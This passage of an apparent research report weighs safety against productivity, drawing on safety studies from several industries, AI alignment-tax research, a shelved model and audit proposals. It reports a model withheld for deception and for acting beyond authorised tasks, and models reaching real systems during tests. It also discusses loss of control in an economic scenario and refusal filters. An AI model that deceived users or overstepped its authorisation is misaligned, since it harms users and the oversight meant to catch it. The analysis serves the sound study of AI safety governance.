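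This doesn't show that injuring people helps a company survive, because a busy company has more chances to injure someone than one running out of orders. Claims may therefore partly reflect good business. The researchers tried to account for this by controlling for growth, output per worker, staff turnover and industry, but they had only indirect measures of some of these and couldn't observe how claims and survival were connected. The evidence better supports their more cautious conclusion that a company can neglect safety for years without suffering in the market, and that large companies are best able to do so.

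In nuclear power, by contrast, safety and output rose together. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Because the new owners sold power in a competitive market rather than at regulated prices, some policymakers feared they would cut corners on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not. The reactors that were sold became safer and generated more electricity.

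A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and a safety problem can shut it down for a long time. An owner that depends on market sales therefore has a strong reason to avoid safety problems. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent faults that would take a model offline, but that reason doesn't extend to harm that doesn't interrupt the model's operation or sales.

### Why the findings can all be true

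| Researchers | What changed | What they counted as output | What happened to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | A random inspection | Sales, jobs, credit ratings, survival | No detectable change |
| Boudreau | Enforcement of safety committees | Production per worker | No sign of a loss; large losses unlikely |
| Gowrisankaran and colleagues | A disaster at another mine | Coal per hour of work | Fell by 11% |
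| Pagell and colleagues | Nothing: they compared safer firms with less safe ones | Years in business | Up to 56% longer at firms with injury claims |
| Hausman | New owners who sold at market prices | Electricity | Rose |

The changes differed greatly in size. An inspector might make a factory put a guard on a saw, which costs little and prevents an obvious injury. After a disaster, a mine might send extra people to check its roofs and gas levels on every shift. In the table for the team with 100 hours, the factory would be near the top and the mine near the bottom.

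The studies also made different kinds of comparisons. Levine and colleagues measured what happened when outsiders made a company fix something, whereas Pagell and colleagues compared companies whose safety practices had differed for years. One required repair may have no visible effect on a company's survival, even if spending more on safety than its competitors year after year would slowly weaken the company.

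Who pays for an accident matters at least as much. A nuclear plant's owner loses income when the reactor stops, but an Oregon company passes much of the cost of an injury to the worker and the insurer. Safety is more likely to raise a company's output when the company itself would bear the loss from an accident. This suggests sorting an AI developer's safety work by who would bear the harm. Preventing a model from deleting a customer's files protects sales, while preventing it from helping a terrorist mostly protects people who are not customers.

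### Fast and stable software teams

Software teams are closer to the daily work of an AI developer. DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed them for more than a decade. It measures "throughput", or how quickly changes reach users, and "instability", or how often those changes fail or need unplanned repairs. According to IBM's *Apa itu Metrik DORA?*, DORA's research showed that teams can have both speed and stability.

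The latest annual survey partly supports this. According to cusy's summary, *DORA Report 2025*, the two highest-performing of the survey's seven types of team combined speed with stability, and they made up about 40% of teams. About 15% of teams did good, stable work at a deliberate pace, another 17% had stable systems but lost time to inefficient processes, and 7% were both slow and unstable. Many teams can evidently have both speed and stability, but stability alone does not make a team fast.

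AI tools seem to be changing the relationship. In an earlier survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% less stability, according to the newsletter *DORA's middle is collapsing. AI is the accelerant*. By 2025 the link with throughput had turned positive, as the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out, but teams that used more AI still had more failures. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) suggests that teams have adapted for speed but their underlying systems have not yet adapted.

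Testing can become a bottleneck, just as code review can. The Japanese technology site @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026) covers a 2026 DORA report which warns that testing and approval can hold up the larger volume of code that AI produces. CircleCI (2026), which sells automated testing and delivery, found that among its customers, the number of times teams ran these processes each day rose by 59% on average in a year, but by only 4% for the median team. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled theirs. CircleCI credits good testing, which it sells, but a team can also run more tests because more of its changes fail.

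None of this settles whether careful work makes teams faster, because good tools could make a team both faster and more stable. Suppose one team has excellent tools and another has poor ones. When they are careful, the first ships 20 changes a week and 5% fail, while the second ships five and 15% fail. When they rush, the first ships 22 and 8% fail, while the second ships six and 20% fail. In a survey, the faster team would look more stable whether or not they were rushing, even though rushing raises the failure rate of both.

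DORA's surveys also rely largely on what people say about their own teams. A company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams more automated tests or stricter reviews, then counting the useful changes they ship and the failures over the following year. But this would still only count failures such as outages, so a model with a dangerous hidden ability could pass every test and be recorded as a fast, stable release.

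### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is AI researchers' term for the performance, computing power or time a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, helped to popularise the term in a 2019 talk and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. If the tax were zero, developers would give up nothing by making their models behave as intended. The higher it is, the greater a careful developer's disadvantage against a careless one.

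Early tests focused on how safety methods affected models' performance. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a long prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made small models, but not the largest ones, worse at some other tasks. A few months later, Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models on people's preferences and found that small models lost ability, while larger ones did as well as before or better.

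In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of one of these models to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. The training made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French, but mixing in some of the original training material greatly reduced the loss. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

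These older results came from methods that mainly made models more helpful, so it is unsurprising that customers preferred the resulting models. The loss in performance is easier to see when a developer trains a model to refuse requests. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that teaching reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning, which they called a "safety tax". The training that made models refuse most reliably also weakened their reasoning the most. The researchers used openly available models and fairly simple training methods, so a frontier developer might do better.

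Developers can also add filters around a model without changing the model itself. In early 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported on filters that block requests for help with weapons. The filters increased the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. A year later Anthropic described a version that needed only about 1% more computing power and refused about 0.05% of traffic. These figures don't include the staff hours needed to build and run the filters.

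### The model that OpenAI shelved

Safety practices lower output most visibly when they make a developer miss a release date. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

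OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Judged by dates alone, the decision delayed the company's new top model by roughly a month. The real cost could be higher, because OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent on finishing GPT-6.1 Astra, apart from any work it reused. But it could also be lower, because customers don't want such a model either, and some of the sales OpenAI gave up might have turned into complaints.

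In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This is direct testimony that safety work can delay releases, but it isn't a measurement, and a company criticized for rushing has a reason to say it has slowed down. OpenAI could make the claim easier to check by publishing each model's planned and actual release dates and the number of days that safety work added.

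### One company, the industry and the public

A delay can cause much larger losses for one company than for everyone else. Suppose a developer postpones a launch by a month and loses $400 million in sales, but customers spend $350 million of that on a competitor's model. The industry as a whole has lost only $50 million in sales, while the managers who decide on the launch see a loss of $400 million. Customers have lost a little convenience, or perhaps nothing if the two models are equally good.

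How much a company improves public safety by delaying a model also depends on its competitor. If the competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the public may be hardly any safer. If both companies delay, neither loses customers to the other, so a rule that covers every developer can cost each of them less than taking the same precaution alone. They could still lose customers to developers in countries that don't apply the rule.

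An accident at one company can also reduce output at others. The 11% fall in productivity that Gowrisankaran and colleagues measured was at mines that had not had the disaster. A mine that prevented an explosion would therefore have protected its neighbours' output as well as its own, without being paid for it. An AI catastrophe could similarly turn customers, courts or governments against every developer, including the more careful ones.

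The team with 100 hours shows how a company's interest can differ from the public's. The team gets the most done with about 11 hours of checks. Suppose that its faults also harm outsiders, and that this harm is equivalent to losing 10 hours of output when the team spends 11 hours on checks, but only four when it spends 20. Going from 11 hours to 20 would reduce the team's output by about three hours and the harm to outsiders by about six. The public would gain overall, but a manager who counted only the team's output would refuse. Pagell and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about Oregon and argue that companies won't provide safe workplaces if governments rely on the market alone.

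### How much delay would safety need?

How much time the public should give up depends on how much protection safety research produces, which nobody knows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) examines what this uncertainty means for two promises a government might make. One is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline that keeps every stage of AI development from arriving more than a year late, so that a rival country can't take the lead.

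In his model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. The danger at any moment is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

so each addition of about 0.69 to S halves the danger. Gan applies this to the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. Without any slowdown, he assumes, that would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

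The final model in this scenario is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the developer has to halve the danger 5.8 times. At Gan's central guess for the productivity of safety research, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even with every chip assigned to it, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. With a year's delay, the developer has 30 months in total, but it also has to spend some computing power on building the models.

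| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's central guess | Shortest possible time to learn enough | Can a government promise both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes, at a cost of about 4% of the value of services to customers over five years |
| 69% | 25 months | Yes, at a cost of about 13% |
| 60% | 29 months | Unknown |
| 50% | 34 months | No |

To keep both promises, the developer would first work only on safety and then catch up. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples each year. After a year of only safety work, the developer could therefore repeat its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If productivity were 69% of the central guess, this would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe.

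Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss over five years is only 13% because services become so much more valuable later. Society might accept that trade-off, but few companies could survive two and a half years without sales or outside funding.

If safety research produced nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because the developer would spend longer running each dangerous model without learning how to control it. In that case, one set of limits in Gan's scenario, which caps capability research and reserves a quarter of computing power for safety, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A developer that delays a launch therefore can't assume that the delay improves safety, because the effect depends on what its staff learn in the extra time.

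Uncertainty also affects the choice of rule. A government that fixes how much computing power goes to safety can predict the delay but not the risk, while one that sets a ceiling on risk can't predict the delay. In Gan's scenario, a ceiling that takes exactly one year to meet under his central guess would take 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

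Gan took most of the important numbers from one forecasting group's judgements and presents them as a scenario rather than as estimates. Many forecasters think catastrophe is much less likely than 75%. He also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, but a real developer might relabel capability research as safety research, since the two can be hard to tell apart. The ranking of the output losses is more useful than their exact sizes. A government that had to allow for safety research being only 69% as productive as the central guess would have to ask customers to give up about three times as much output as one that could rule out anything below that guess. Good measurements of what safety research achieves could therefore reduce the output that people have to give up for it.

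## Which changes to structure and incentives have worked in high-hazard industries?

Better measurements of safety research help a developer only if someone there can act on them when a launch is due. After serious accidents, the US Navy gave independent engineers the power to stop a submarine from sailing, American nuclear operators began inspecting one another, and American aviation regulators waived penalties for many honest mistakes that pilots reported. All three arrangements have lasted for decades, and there are good reasons to think they helped. But nobody tested them in a trial, and each relied on conditions that AI developers mostly lack.

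### Proof before a submarine sails

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), delivered to a congressional committee, gives the Navy's best reconstruction. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing didn't delay the ship. Of those, 14% were substandard, which implies more than 400 weak joints across the submarine. At least one probably failed at depth. Seawater then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air system that should have lifted the submarine to the surface.

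Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out of submarines and make sure they can recover from flooding. Three independent offices share the work. Programme managers look after cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and approves any exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits everyone. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

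That evidence consists of signed records of each weld, test and part. If a record is missing, the Navy won't certify the work, even if it was done well. Even a manager who cares only about the schedule has a reason to want complete records, because a gap will delay the ship. The records could still become a formality, so auditors also inspect a sample of the equipment and watch work in progress. Workers who later open a certified system for repairs have to document and sign for the work before the Navy treats the system as certified again.

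Staff also take compulsory annual training based on the loss of the Thresher. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Burke's finding about dread suggests that this could work better than a lecture, although Sullivan gives no measurements of its effect.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Luck can't plausibly explain so large a drop, but better submarines could explain part of it, since the earlier period began with vessels from the First World War. Sullivan's totals also combine losses from flooding with losses from causes SUBSAFE doesn't address, such as fire.

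SUBSAFE has had lapses. In the mid-1980s, after several equipment failures, the Navy reviewed the programme and found complacency "fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat its standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality office only in 1985, so part of the structure that outsiders now admire was added later to correct problems. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the programme, reports that a senior admiral was still warning against "ignorance, arrogance and complacency" more than 50 years after the Thresher sank.

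SUBSAFE also needs engineers who know enough to overrule other engineers. Starting in 1998, NAVSEA hired more than 1,000 engineers but gained only 300 overall because so many left. Sullivan told Congress he worried about whether NAVSEA could keep providing enough technical support and oversight.

### A simulation of NASA's technical authority

NASA borrowed the Navy's idea after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA had told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that the safety organisation did not work that way. NASA then created an Independent Technical Authority, whose senior engineers, called technical warrant holders, controlled safety standards and exceptions to them. They had their own budget and chain of command, so the managers responsible for launches could not pressure them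 directly.

NASA asked researchers at MIT to help assess the new authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the simulation they built, which had nine linked parts. One part represented the authority, and the others included launch rates, the ageing of the shuttles, the skills of safety staff, learning from incidents, and how successful managers thought the programme was. The researchers ran the model 200 times, varying the authority's starting conditions by up to 30% in either direction.

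In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its credibility rose quickly, then slipped as success made safety look like a solved problem and managers moved resources to more urgent work. In the remaining runs, the authority had too little money, staff or support, and its influence collapsed. Accidents eventually persuaded the simulated managers to spend more on safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make use of the extra spending. Its overworked staff began granting many exceptions so the shuttle could keep flying.

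Part of the collapse came from a bottleneck in investigations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can properly investigate ten problems a month and usually gets eight. If it gets more than ten, it rushes them all, and half come back the next month. After one month with 12 problems, six return and join the usual eight, making 14. The monthly load then climbs towards 16, even though only eight problems a month are new. The team can't catch up without more investigators or a way to share the work. Dulac and colleagues recommended spreading technical decisions more widely for this reason.

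They also looked for early signs of decline. In the simulation, the exceptions that the authority granted piled up only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning, provided that people were still reporting them. The most promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since staff know which jobs carry prestige. NASA could track this through job applications and turnover.

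One weakness of the design was that the warrant holders, though independent, got much of their information from "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects they were assessing. The authority's decisions also depended on safety analyses by other NASA staff and contractors. Keeping the authority effective therefore meant protecting the time and independence of the people who supplied the evidence, as well as those who signed the decisions.

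The simulation can't show how likely such an authority is to succeed, because the share of successful runs depends on starting conditions that Dulac and colleagues chose. They built the model from interviews, accident reports, NASA's plans and their own experience. It also covers about 80 years, far longer than the shuttle flew. The warning signs are its useful result in practice, though the researchers said these still needed testing in the real organisation.

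### Nuclear operators inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators saw that one company's accident could threaten them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, accredits training and circulates lessons from incidents. By early 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The inspectors include people who do the same job for other operators.

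INPO changes incentives mainly for executives. It grades each plant and presents the results at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where a bad grade is embarrassing. If a plant's managers resist its advice, INPO can take the matter to their superiors, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where it helped get managers replaced. Executives also have money at stake in one another's plants, because American law requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

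*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known study of INPO, draws on well over a hundred interviews and describes INPO as a powerful force behind the industry's improvement. But the government's nuclear regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the two effects are hard to separate. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to anti-nuclear protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Peer review has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the regulator could have prevented this by following their own procedures.

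INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will talk openly, though the regulator can see them. In 1985 an industry-commissioned review recommended publishing the names of the best and worst plants. The operators accepted every recommendation except that one. Secrecy may encourage frankness, but outsiders have to trust that a low grade leads to repairs.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster wanted oil companies to create a safety body similar to the nuclear industry's INPO. The commission argued that the whole oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that the commission considered passing evaluations of drilling projects to insurers and regulators, which would have given the evaluations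 financial consequences. But Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* points out that oil companies would have good reason to worry about exposing their secrets. Nuclear operators had less to fear when they founded INPO, because most of them sold electricity in separate regions.

### Reports that protect the people who file them

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting. There was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

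The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. Pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. The airline pilots' union asked for the reports to go to NASA instead, because NASA could not punish anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, with NASA receiving the reports.

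Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others now have a reason to report their own mistakes. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA won't fine them or suspend their licence for a violation if it was unintentional, they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and they had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, and the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. NASA's analysts remove all identifying details from the report, return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

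People trust the system enough to use it. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, and the total is now more than two million. By the end of 2023, NASA had used the reports to send 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts led to simple repairs. After one, Los Angeles airport decided to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

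It is much harder to show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many reasons, including better aircraft. NASA accepts that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. NASA also can't order anyone to fix anything, so the system depends on the FAA and airports to act on its alerts. It also depends on the FAA to keep its promise not to punish people who report.

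### Can any organisation avoid disasters?

In the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. In their account, leaders and staff agree that safety and performance both matter, people on the spot can make urgent decisions, everyone studies small errors, and backups cover for failures.

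The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued more pessimistically after Three Mile Island that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways ("interactive complexity") and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene ("tight coupling"). Backups can make such a system more complicated and therefore more dangerous. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core.

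In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He described a long series of close calls in a record that had looked very reliable because no weapon had ever exploded by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis, an intruder at one air base, probably a bear, set off an alarm that triggered the wrong signal at another base and sent pilots to planes carrying nuclear weapons. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, partly because the organisations had often played down their failures instead of learning from them.

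Engineers have since criticised both sides. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the organisations La Porte and his colleagues studied were safe partly because their work was simpler than it looked. Air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to correct a mistake in time, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. Staff at these organisations also understood their technology almost completely. NASA never understood the shuttle that well, and at any given time the shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for problems engineers had not fully resolved.

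Dulac, Marais and Leveson also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because backups are only one way to make a system safer. Engineers can remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues had already objected in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the debate confuses reliability with safety. An AI agent that completes every task it is given is reliable, but it is unsafe if it breaks into another company's systems to do so.

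A frontier developer resembles the shuttle programme more than an aircraft carrier, since even the people who build its models don't fully understand them. Alert staff and good habits are therefore unlikely to be enough. Physical separation is more promising for some hazards. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one configuration mistake connected models to the internet. That mistake could not have given them access if the test computers had been physically disconnected from it.

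### Conditions that AI developers lack

At a 2024 workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). This would be difficult because the older industries had several advantages that AI developers lack.

| What helped | In older industries | At frontier developers in December 2026 |
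|---|---|---|
| Agreed tests of safety | A weld passes or fails an inspection | No agreed test can show that a model is safe |
| Slow-changing technology | The Navy has used one safety manual, with revisions, for several classes of submarine since 1974 | Companies may release new models weeks apart |
| Shared liability | Reactor owners help pay for one another's accidents | Apparently no common fund |
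| Few commercial secrets | Most nuclear operators served separate regions | Developers compete for the same customers |
| A strong regulator | Operators can lose their licences | Companies face fines but have no operating licence to lose |

The lack of agreed tests matters most for copying SUBSAFE. An engineer can sign a record that a joint held at a certain pressure, but nobody can yet sign a comparable record that a model won't deceive its users. Engineers can still prove that they isolated a test computer, connected a training run to its monitors or restricted access to model weights. A developer could start with those precautions and refuse to begin a run until the records were complete. This would leave out the hardest risks, as SUBSAFE leaves out fires and weapons, but it would cover several of the failures developers disclosed in 2026.

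There is some reason to think enforcing known precautions would help. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They argue that better methods won't be enough unless developers also have stronger incentives to use them.

Confidential reporting looks easier to transfer because it doesn't require people to know in advance what a safe model looks like. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had models enter real systems during tests, and a neutral body could have passed a warning from the first company to the others without naming it. NASA's paper warns that reports inside a single company often stay there, and that the company may be tempted to suppress them for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity. But aviation's reporting system works because the FAA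 can waive the penalty that pilots fear. An AI engineer is more likely to fear losing a job or shares, and only the employer can promise not to take those away. Companies would have to make that promise in writing, or a law would have to provide the same protection.

### Outside and internal auditors

The most detailed proposal for AI so far, *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, resembles INPO's inspections but uses independent auditors instead of competitors. The auditors would examine a whole company, including how it divides computing power and makes safety decisions. They would read internal records and interview staff under strict confidentiality, which could ease concerns about exposing commercial secrets.

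The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives them more access to private information and is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Findings would expire once the facts behind them changed. Such expiry suits AI better than a visit every 24 months and resembles the Navy's rule that repairs reopen a submarine's certification.

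INPO's inspectors are backed by an industry that fears sharing the blame for an accident, but a commercial auditor may be more afraid of losing a client. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for rules to stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for a separate body that would check auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It asks for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Without such protections, the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could become the kind of paperwork that Michael Power described.

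Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and report to the board, not to the managers they examine. They can see daily work between outside audits and notice when a rushed team stops following a procedure. But they work for the company, which can cut their budget or disband their team. The Navy uses both internal and outside audits, with shipyards auditing themselves and NAVSEA auditing the shipyards. Most frontier developers had written little about internal audit when SaferAI graded their frameworks.

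Neither kind of auditor would necessarily have the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, whereas a SUBSAFE office can hold up a submarine until someone resolves its objection. A developer could adopt the Navy's rule by requiring separate approval from the product's manager, a technical authority and a safety office, and by giving the last two budgets that the manager does not control. Its board could then monitor whether the company's most respected engineers still want to work in those two offices, since a loss of interest was the warning sign in the NASA simulation.
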